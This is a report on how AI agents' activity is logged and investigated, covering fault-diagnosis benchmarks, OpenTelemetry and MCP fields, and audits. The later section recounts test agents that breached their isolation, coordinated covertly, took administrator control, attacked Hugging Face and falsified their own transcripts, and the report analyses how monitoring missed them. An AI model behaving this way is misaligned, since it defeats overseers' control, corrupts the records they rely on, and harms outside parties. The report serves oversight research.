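The TRAIL benchmark requires more detailed answers. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 841 labelled errors in more than twenty categories. Raj, Lee and colleagues tested recent models on it in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 14.3% on joint accuracy, which requires a model to get both the location and the category of an error right. Its score rose to 20.7% when the researchers told it over three further turns to look for evidence it had not yet examined.

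That instruction also raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 on a set of 50 failures with much longer records, while merely asking the model to reconsider raised it to 0.479. On the short Who&When logs, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because the model had already read everything and the instruction led it to change correct answers. A firm that uses a model to read its logs should therefore check which entries the model has opened before asking it to reconsider.

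### When no single step is to blame

Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. They found that always naming the last step as the faulty one, without reading the log, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs.

In most of those failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, so by convention the label marked the point where it stopped. To find out how often a decisive step existed, the researchers replayed the recorded actions and looked for one after which the goal could no longer be reached. They found one in 66 of 596 failures (11%). The share ranged from 0% to 87% across other agents and tasks.

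Guessing where a mistake is by a simple position rule works less well on other datasets. On Who&When, the best such rule scores only 12% to 16%. The later systems do better than that, but some of the early results were no better than the rule. In TRAVERSE, the first mistakes are spread through the runs, which makes their position harder to guess.

The finding still matters for logging standards. If a standard required a log to identify "the step that caused the failure", there would be no correct step to name when an agent abandoned a loan application halfway. A better standard would require enough detail to show what the agent had finished, what remained and why the run ended.

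### Removing parts of the log

The most useful experiments for a logging standard test how well faults can be found in the same run when its log contains more or less information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 220 failures from three agent systems in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Their main method found the decisive step 30% of the time with the full trace, 19% without the inputs that each agent received, and 17% when descriptions of the system were also removed. Its accuracy at naming the responsible component fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. They also judged that in at least 21% of cases in the Who&When dataset, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

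These figures are for a reader who knows the correct answer to the agent's task. Without that answer, the full-trace score was 26%. An investigator of a disputed loan would often lack it too, since the parties disagree about what the right decision was.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) removed fields more systematically. Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of agents updating a record and planted a fault in 216 of them. In each of these, the agent chose a valid reference to the wrong record at an early step, then handled that record properly at every later step. In the loan case, the equivalent would be an agent picking the wrong one of two credit files under the same name, then retrieving the file, applying the cut-off and recording the refusal without error.

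With the full trace, the five models found the faulty step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With only metadata, such as event types, statuses and the links between events, none exceeded 0.5%, although they could still detect almost every failure. A second test, on 144 of the faulty traces, showed which fields made the difference:

| What the log contained | Faulty step found, range across five models |
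|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
| Everything except the agent's choice of reference | 0% |
| Everything except the data showing what each reference pointed to | 9–66% |
| Everything except tool inputs, outputs and changes of state | 81–100% |
| The choice, what references pointed to, who acted, and the final check | 86–100% |
| Only tool activity, the final check and the final status | 0% |

The zero in the second row follows from the design. The traces came in pairs that differed only in where the agent made the wrong choice, so without that field the two logs were identical and no reader could have told them apart. This comparison applies Janssen's test of adequacy experimentally. The other rows are more informative. Four of the five models did as well or better without the tool details, so adding detail to a log does not always make it more useful.

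The faults were artificial, though, and unusually easy to trace once the right field was present. When Zhu and Pu gave the same models 218 of Chen and colleagues' natural failures, the models found the right step from the full logs only 10% to 24% of the time. With the content blanked out, they again never found it.

They also tested a version limited to fields with a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry, and it did no better than metadata. They chose those fields conservatively, so the result doesn't show that OpenTelemetry itself is inadequate. TRAIL's traces use the OpenTelemetry format, and readers can find at least some errors in them. The result raises more concern about Sharif's draft format, because nobody could find this kind of fault from a log that holds only hashes of inputs and outputs.

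### Naming a cause without enough evidence

Zhu and Pu also showed the models pairs of identical logs from runs with different faults, and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. Every model declined to name a cause when the log was sparse. When the log was detailed but lacked the fact needed to tell the faults apart, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5%.

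Telling the models to first rule out alternative causes brought GPT-5.5 down to 38.9% and Claude Opus 5 to zero, but made no difference to the two worst models. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer in 34% of cases where the log contained the answer, up from 24%.

A confident diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that a log is adequate. To show that its log can explain refusals, the software firm should remove the deciding entry from some test cases and report how often the log's reader still names a cause.

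### Repeating a run

An investigator can also try rerunning the agent, changing one thing at a time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this required a lot of extra equipment and raised the share of decisive steps identified only from 30% to 33%.

Repeating a run exactly is difficult. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the likeliest next token (a word or part of one). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

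Other users' traffic caused the differences. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. With ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then changes too. When the researchers replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the same approach into a second serving system.

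Mahale's twelve requirements already cover most of what a log needs for a repeatable run: complete inputs, the random key, the tools' replies, and the versions of the model, software and hardware. The experiment shows that the log should also state whether the serving software's results depend on batch size. It should record the number of chips too, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this can change the output. The software firm would have to get both facts from the company that runs the model. If that company's results depend on batch size, the loan agent's own inputs won't be enough to repeat the run, and a rerun that approves the loan won't prove that the bank falsified the original refusal. The log should always include the original output, since it may be impossible to reproduce.

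### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old now, but the method would work just as well on a loan agent.

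The text may also be missing, because some makers hide their models' reasoning. Raj and colleagues warn that this was true of many of the runs they studied, so the real cause may lie in a part of the run that outsiders can't see. Where the text is available, it often contains no warning. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data, in their wider collection of runs, and the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of these cases.

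Reasoning text is still worth keeping because it can show that the model had detected a fact, or help investigators decide where to look next. But the sentence "Refuse: score below 600" in the loan log establishes only that the model produced that sentence. Besides swapping the score, the bank could test the reason by changing the applicant's address and keeping the score fixed. If the decision changes but the written reason doesn't, the reason is incomplete. In Zhu and Pu's tests, the indispensable field was the agent's actual choice, not its explanation, and software can record that choice without relying on the explanation.

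### What logging costs

These studies measure the size of logs and the price of reading them, but none compares how long the same agent takes with full logging on and off. The 50 long records that Raj and colleagues collected had a median size of 1.05 MiB, including configuration files and other material besides the trace. At that size, a company with 1,000 runs a day would accumulate about 190 GiB in six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. A four-step loan run would need far less space.

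Reading logs costs much more than storing them. Having Claude Opus 4.8 read a TRAIL trace once cost an average of $1.59, and the longer search cost $3.43. A company that had every one of those 1,000 daily runs read once would pay roughly $1,600 a day, so most companies will read only a selection.

Repeatable serving is slower than standard serving, apart from any time that logging adds. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a single chip, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the improved repeatable version, not yet fully optimised, took 42 seconds.

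### Human readers and legal questions

None of these experiments tested human review by giving people different versions of a log and counting their correct conclusions. The closest evidence comes from the people who wrote the answer keys. For Who&When, three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues' annotators also agreed less about the step where the fault occurred than about the component responsible. If experts with time and a clear definition disagree, a score measured against their labels contains some error, and a regulator's staff would probably find the work no easier.

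Most of the tests also start with a run already known to have failed. In practice, finding that run may be the hard part. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, which ordinary logs don't contain, and allowed it to flag 10% of good runs by mistake. Three out of four alerts would be false if 5% of runs failed, and about 94% would be false if 1% failed.

The experiments also did not test falsified logs. The researchers hid fields, but nobody rewrote an entry to mislead the reader or deleted an embarrassing run. The question was almost always which step or component went wrong. No reader had to decide whether a bank had relied on inaccurate data, whether a loan officer could have intervened, or whether the system was still the version that the provider had put on the market. Janssen's planned expert panels would begin to test such questions. A fuller trial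 would give loan officers, lawyers and market surveillance staff a mixture of complete, incomplete and falsified logs, and would count "this cannot be determined from the log" as a correct answer whenever it was true.

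## What deployed AI agents and their tools record

A deployed agent's log may never have contained the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, which readers in the fault-finding experiments had unless researchers deliberately removed them. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI software leave out prompts, answers and tool results by default, and some model-hosting companies have offered customers a service with no logging.

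### Who can record what

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, worked out which organisations are in a position to record an agent's activity. They use "deployer" for a company that runs an AI system and serves it to users. That covers the company hosting the language model and also the software firm, if it runs the loan agent itself, whereas under the AI Act the deployer is the bank. Applied to the loan agent, their analysis looks roughly like this:

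| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model host (the company running the language model) | The text that the agent sends to the model, and the model's reply | Whether the refusal reached the bank's loan system |
| Application operator (the software firm or the bank) | Every input, model reply and tool call | What happened inside the model host or the credit bureau |
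| Tool supplier (the credit bureau) | The lookup request and the record it returned | The refusal and the reason for it |
| Computing provider (a cloud company renting out machines) | How much computing power its customer uses | What the agent decided |

The application operator has the fullest view, but tool suppliers have their own reasons to keep logs, such as spotting abuse and improving their service. Chan and colleagues expect the operator's log to be useful for seeing how a tool affected the agent, and the supplier's log for seeing what agents are doing to the tool.

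An organisation can also see text without keeping it. A model host, for example, can scan requests for abuse as they pass and store nothing. By 2024 some cloud companies were offering this to business customers who worried about their trade secrets, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Under Google's terms, the host would have deleted its copy of the loan agent's call on 15 January, probably before the applicant had decided to complain. Contracts, and occasionally court orders, determine how long a host keeps its copy, so the software firm shouldn't count on one being there.

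Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to outlast the agent, because some harms become visible only after years. If a new agent takes over the old one's memory and instructions, an investigator may need to read both logs as a single record.

### Models on private machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own hardware without a model host. If the bank ran the loan agent this way, its software could still log everything, but no outside company would hold the prompts, so an investigator would have nothing to compare with the bank's logs. A person running an agent at home might keep no log at all.

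Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to regain some visibility. Computing providers can notice very large deployments by the computing power they use, and could ask those customers to show that they keep records. This would miss a single agent running on a laptop. Tool suppliers could refuse requests from agents without an identifier, but an agent can get around that by using the supplier's website as a person would.

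Both ideas have serious drawbacks. A few computing providers dominate the market, so having them watch their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if useful tools accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies' agents even where the logging was excessive. Chan and colleagues therefore present these as options for further research and favour trying voluntary standards, perhaps limited to the riskiest tools. That limit seems right, since a credit bureau has good reason to demand identification before it releases someone's debt records, but a weather service has no such reason to demand it before giving a forecast.

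A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still described visibility into agents as limited, but noted that developers can build an AI agent to record its own activity in detail, which nobody can do with a human agent. Engineers have since made more progress on shared formats for such records.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for AI

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one step in a trace a span, and each span has a start and an end time. The conventions give each field a standard name, so that one program can read entries written by another. For a call to a language model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* divides the main fields as follows:

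- **Required:** the type of operation and the model's provider
- **Required where they exist:** the model requested, the conversation's identifier, the type of any error, and the random seed if the request included one
- **Recommended:** the model that actually answered, settings such as temperature, the number of tokens, and the reason the model stopped
- **Only if switched on:** the instructions, the input text, the output text and the list of available tools.

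An authority checking for a substantial modification under the AI Act would need the exact name of the model that answered, which the conventions recommend recording but don't require. The name of the model requested can be less exact. In the conventions' example, software requests "gpt-4" and gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613". The recorded provider name can also be wrong, because many services imitate OpenAI's interface and the logging software has to infer the provider.

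OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because it is often large and sensitive, and because the people who maintain a system shouldn't necessarily see its users' data. The default is sensible for engineers who want to know why a service is slow, but it can easily lead a firm to believe it logs more than it does. For example, Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows how a single line of code starts recording every call to OpenAI's models, but capturing the contents of those calls takes a separate setting.

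With the default settings, entry 4 of the loan log, in which the agent recorded the refusal, would come out like this:

| Field | Value for entry 4 | In the log by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier and parent step | Links to entries 1–3 | Yes |
| Start time | 2028-01-12 09:14:10 | Yes |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | record_decision | Recommended |
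| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_0412 | Recommended, if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Applicant A-2093, refuse | **Missing** |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Refusal recorded | **Missing** |
| Version of the lending rule | 600 cut-off, version 3 | **No standard field** |
| Who authorised the call | Unknown | **No standard field** |
| Whether a loan officer could have stopped it | Unknown | **No standard field** |

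A reader would learn that the agent used a tool called "record_decision" at 09:14:10, and that it worked. They would not learn the applicant's name or the decision. They would not see the score of 571 either, because it is part of the credit-record tool's result. This is close to the metadata-only log in Zhu and Pu's experiment, from which models almost never found the faulty step. Mahale's view that most tracing tools already let a reader reconstruct a run holds only once someone has turned on content recording, because Mahale's basic level includes every input and output.

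A firm that wants the text can put it in the trace, which OpenTelemetry suggests mainly for testing or where privacy rules allow it. Or it can keep the text in a separate store with its own access controls and put a reference in the trace, which suits live systems with sensitive data. An engineer could then trace a fault in the loan agent without reading about the applicant's debts. But in April 2026 the conventions still listed a common way to write that reference as future work, so an investigator might have both the trace and the text and struggle to match them.

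Many engineering teams also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but it doesn't help an applicant whose run was left out. OpenTelemetry recommends sending text to the separate store whether or not the trace is kept, so a firm could keep the prompt but have no record of the steps around it.

The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as "Development" and asks existing logging tools to keep producing the older version until users choose the newer one. Two firms can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different field names. The project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports that this repository had no official release by 21 August. A regulator could reasonably recommend the format now, but would have trouble requiring it by law until the field names are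 stable.

### What the Model Context Protocol specifies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open set of rules for connecting agents to tools. The credit bureau could offer its lookup through an MCP server, and any agent with an MCP client could then call it. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of agents in use, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but MCP is clearly widespread enough for its rules on records to matter.

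MCP's Logging feature lets a server send the client messages such as "Connection failed" while it handles a request. Under the current text of Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send these messages only if the client asks for them in its request, they must not contain personal identifying information, and the client may discard them. They help with debugging but could never show why the bank refused a particular applicant.

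Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated its logging feature in the July release. The feature still works, but they advise developers to move to OpenTelemetry or to a program's ordinary channel for error messages. The Python documentation says the protocol itself has no replacement for the feature. The PHP kit's documentation, *Logging*, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for removal.

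The release improved tracing by fixing the names under which a trace identifier travels with a tool call. According to the preview of the release from Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now follow a call from the agent's application to the MCP server and on to whatever the server calls next. This could settle the dispute over the corrupted score. If the loan agent sent its trace identifier with the lookup and the bureau stored it, an investigator could match the two organisations' entries and see that the bureau had sent 671 and the agent had recorded 571. But the tracing note by Model Context Protocol covers only how to write the identifier when an agent sends one, and doesn't require agents to send it or bureaus to keep it.

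Some of the release's other changes affect what a log can show:

- Each request over the web must name the tool in a header. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools could therefore record which tool the agent called without opening the contents.
- The session identifier, which used to tie a client's calls together, has gone. Where calls belong together, the server can issue a reference such as a shopping-basket number, and the model passes it back each time. The reference travels as a tool argument, so OpenTelemetry's default settings would leave it out.
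- A tool can stop and ask for confirmation, and the client then repeats the request with the answer attached. If the bank's loan-system tool asked "Record this refusal?", a log of both requests would show that the question had come up and how the client answered.

The last of these would help establish whether a human could have stopped the refusal, though the log would also need to show that a loan officer gave the answer and had the authority to do so. MCP recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call but does not require it, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody watching.

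Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, writes that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. That overstates the gap in tracing, now that the names are fixed. Duraphe has better reason to ask whether a company could find out who authorised an agent's action. According to MCP's roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which let software keep renewing its access, and a working group is still developing a standard way for an agent to act under its own identity or a user's. Until that standard is ready, the bureau's log may show that a valid key was used to request the applicant's record, but not which person or agent used it. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the roadmap also lists audit trails as a need that has no finished specification, and that the maintainers expect most of this work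 to become optional extensions.

### A lender's logs under audit

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes what happened when auditors examined the logs of AI agents that checked applicants' identities for a US consumer credit product. The agents replaced a partly manual process that handled about 100 cases a day. They settled roughly four in five cases on the same day, and human reviewers handled the rest.

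US lenders must tell a refused applicant the main reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that uses agents therefore needs a record of each decision that it can turn into an explanation. Guda and colleagues report that no agent framework in this setting natively produced such a record. The frameworks' logs were good enough for debugging, but the team had to build the rest.

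The most instructive fault was that the system logged its tool calls without the case number that the lender used in its main records. An auditor who started from a refused application couldn't reliably find the documents and checks behind it. The team then required every tool call to carry the case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the tool calls for any case. Every tool had to change to accept the extra field, which would have taken less work at the design stage.

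In another fault, an outdated policy stayed in the document store, and the agents kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. In response, the team had a person approve each new version of a policy, and logged which version the agents used and when. The loan agent could fail in the same way. If the bank had lowered its cut-off to 560 in December and the agent was still using the old rule, a refusal for a score below 600 would look correct in the January log. Only the rule's version would reveal the mistake, and neither the four-entry log nor OpenTelemetry's standard fields for a tool call include it.

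The team also found that the messages between agents were more useful evidence than the individual model calls, because several agents contributed to each decision. An auditor wanted to know which document had led to which reason, and could find this in what one agent had passed to the next.

Guda and colleagues also propose a check that runs before a decision becomes final. A program fetches all the entries for the case and looks for gaps in their numbering. It confirms that they include an approved policy, at least one tool call and a decision, and that personal details were removed from any text sent to a model. If anything is missing, the case goes to a human reviewer. This is a good idea because it finds an inadequate log while someone can still do something about it.

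They also prove that the check passes exactly when a case satisfies their five rules, assuming every tool call and model call goes through the recording software. Like a hash chain, the check would miss a call that bypassed that software or an entry that was false from the start.

The evidence comes from a single deployment, and the people reporting it work for a consultancy and helped build the system. They publish no production records, and the improved logs were tested only in internal reviews, not in a regulator's inspection or a lawsuit. The finding about frameworks may not hold for every product. It is still believable, because the faults are embarrassing to report and because OpenTelemetry's defaults would produce much the same gaps.

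### Cloud advice on contents and retention

Cloud companies publish advice on what customers should log, which gives some idea of what careful customers log. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends that each entry include the time, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, the outcome, and identifiers for the trace, agent and session. The list omits the model version and the tool's inputs. The recorded reason would often be the model's own account, which can leave out factors that influenced the answer.

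The suggested retention periods depend on the purpose of the log:

| Type of log | Suggested retention |
|---|---|
| Debugging | 7–14 days |
| Day-to-day operation | 30–90 days |
| Compliance | 1–7 years |

This division saves money, but it depends on someone deciding correctly which logs are for compliance, and the engineers who set retention periods may never have read the relevant law. If an employer treated its recruitment agent's traces as operational, it would delete them within three months. From December 2027, that would breach the six-month minimum in Article 26 of the AI Act.

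AWS also advises companies to remove personal information before it reaches the log, because everyone who later reads the log is otherwise a privacy risk. For the loan agent, this would hide the applicant's debts from engineers but also destroy the evidence that one of those debts belongs to somebody else. Keeping the full text in a restricted store is better when a person may want to contest the decision.

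AWS's list of common mistakes includes logging only errors, keeping logs where staff can alter them, and having no retention policy. AWS gives no figures for how common these mistakes are, and it sells the storage it recommends as the remedy. The list is more useful for deciding where to look in an audit than for measuring current practice.

### What an outsider can check

Published code and documentation show which entries software can make, but not which settings a company chose, when it deletes the entries, or whether anyone can find the right ones. The lender that Guda and colleagues describe would have looked well prepared from outside, since its agents logged their tool calls. The lender discovered that the entries lacked case numbers only through an internal audit. Surveys can miss the same problems. Before the audit, the lender's staff could truthfully have said that their organisation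 recorded information automatically, as most respondents to Chappidi and colleagues did.

Tool suppliers are better placed than most outsiders to see whether agents are being traced. A large supplier could publish the share of calls it receives that carry a trace identifier, which would show how many of its customers' agents have tracing switched on. It couldn't tell whether those customers keep the traces.

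Another approach would be to recruit recent loan applicants, have them ask the bank to explain its decision, and compare the answers with their own paperwork. An answer that named the wrong debt or score would expose an error. An accurate answer would be harder to interpret, because the bank might have taken it from the log or worked it out afterwards from its lending rules.

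## Investigations that depended on AI logs

Outsiders usually read an AI company's logs only after something has gone wrong, and then often on the company's terms. In the best-documented example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. During the test, about 700 of the agents, which should have had no internet access, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had logs, and an outside team later examined some of OpenAI's.

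### Matching two companies' logs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, but didn't know where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used language models to read the log, and took hours instead of days to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. But it couldn't tell from the log which model was driving the agents.

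Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

The rest of the evidence was at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had no shared trace identifier, so they matched their records on details that happened to appear in both. An agent breaking into a system is unlikely to identify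 itself, so investigators of such cases will depend on both sides keeping ordinary details like server and account names.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its responders to a test in which agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The responders made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. More detailed logs would probably not have helped, because staff had found the important facts but did not act on them strongly enough.

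OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but no outside investigator has checked that estimate.

### Six days at OpenAI

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later.

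The team's two main sources were a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's run, including the reasoning the agent wrote. From these sources, the team established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. A log of the commands that reached Hugging Face could hardly have revealed this motive. Both the agents' written reasoning and their messages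 to one another supported METR's conclusion.

During the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators checked whether these were enough by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, and its own larger test suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

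For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the first set. The team repeated its test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and probably the agent behind six more. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Auditors could use the same test elsewhere. For the loan agent, they could draw 100 lookups at random from the credit bureau's records and count how many appear in the bank's log. The test works only if the bureau has kept its own records and the bank does not choose the sample.

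### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for timestamps that happened to appear in the transcripts, such as a date in a website's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. Many of those timestamps were there only because the agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to.

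The team tested this method on about 139,000 known times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test over-represented stretches of the record with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The ISO draft recommends timestamps but does not require them. In this case, investigators had to spend part of their six days on site reconstructing timestamps, which software can record with almost no overhead.

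Other information was permanently lost. The agents worked in containers, which are isolated software environments, and these were sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased recent activity from the transcript. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Some transcripts also ended too early. A standard could prevent the losses from resets by requiring that each reset start a new section of the log and leave the old one in place.

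Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although all the false entries that the investigators found were small tests. The team learned this only on its third visit, after an automated search for deception had missed it, and could not rule out subtler cases.

Standards should therefore require that the system being recorded cannot write or alter its own record. OpenAI's set-up already met this requirement in part. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but a separate mechanism wrote the transcripts, so the edits did not affect them. A separate recorder still isn't enough if it gets its information from software the agent can control. The recorder should observe the agent's actions from outside the agent's environment, and the agent should have no access to where the log is stored. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries.

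The copy of the message board had a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require the recorder to be outside the AI system's control.

### Using a suspect to read the evidence

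Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators couldn't read most of them. They delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

These analysis agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

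METR thought human readers with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they could not have covered the material in six days. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines might have removed the conflict of interest without sending the transcripts to a competitor. That model's work would also have needed checking, since even an unbiased model can miss things.

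### The terms of access

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its planned remedies and the origin of the behavior in training. It also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

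OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR states that any other redactions important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

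METR accepted no payment apart from the free credit. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgment when editing and negotiating redactions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows why an investigator shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill to be invited back.

Politicians criticised the arrangement more harshly. Senator Josh Hawley complained, according to CyberScoop, that the investigators "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". The investigation's scope did exclude much of both. US Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had asked for. The company had instead referred him to its own publications and the outside report.

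The full transcripts contain working attack methods and possibly credentials, so publishing them would be a bad solution. It would be better to give them to someone with a legal right to see them and a duty to keep them confidential. Common Dreams reports that two experts at the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

OpenAI cooperated more than these complaints suggest. It invited the team back twice, raised its usage limits and helped show that its own first selection of transcripts was incomplete. METR considers this an excellent precedent. It is a good one for companies that want to cooperate, but it gives investigators no way to obtain records from a company that refuses.

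Shortly before the first visit, METR had published a list of the access that a full investigation needs, which The Decoder summarises. The team received only part of it:

| Access on METR's list | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
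| See complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps, and no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data, for example for similar incidents | Not part of the investigation |
| For deeper investigations, test the effect of removing parts of the training data | Not part of the investigation |

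Only the second item is mainly about logs. The first requires the company to keep the model usable, which the AI Act's record-keeping articles do not require. With the model locked away, nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would behave the same way again, or do something worse in other circumstances. Locking it away may have been a sensible precaution, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

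### What the records could explain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds: system factors, such as the model's training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding the user's request. They argue that to tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

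The OpenAI records covered context best. They included the agents' instructions, which allowed only one method of attack per task. The test's developers estimated that the allowed method could not work on 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board, where other agents made further requests of them. On cognitive factors, the transcripts showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining it anyway. A simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely, as far as the written reasoning can be trusted.

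The records were much less useful for explaining the system itself. OpenAI says it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. To support this, it reviewed the reasoning text from one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training continued. It could do this only because it had kept the text. The outside team did not check these claims.

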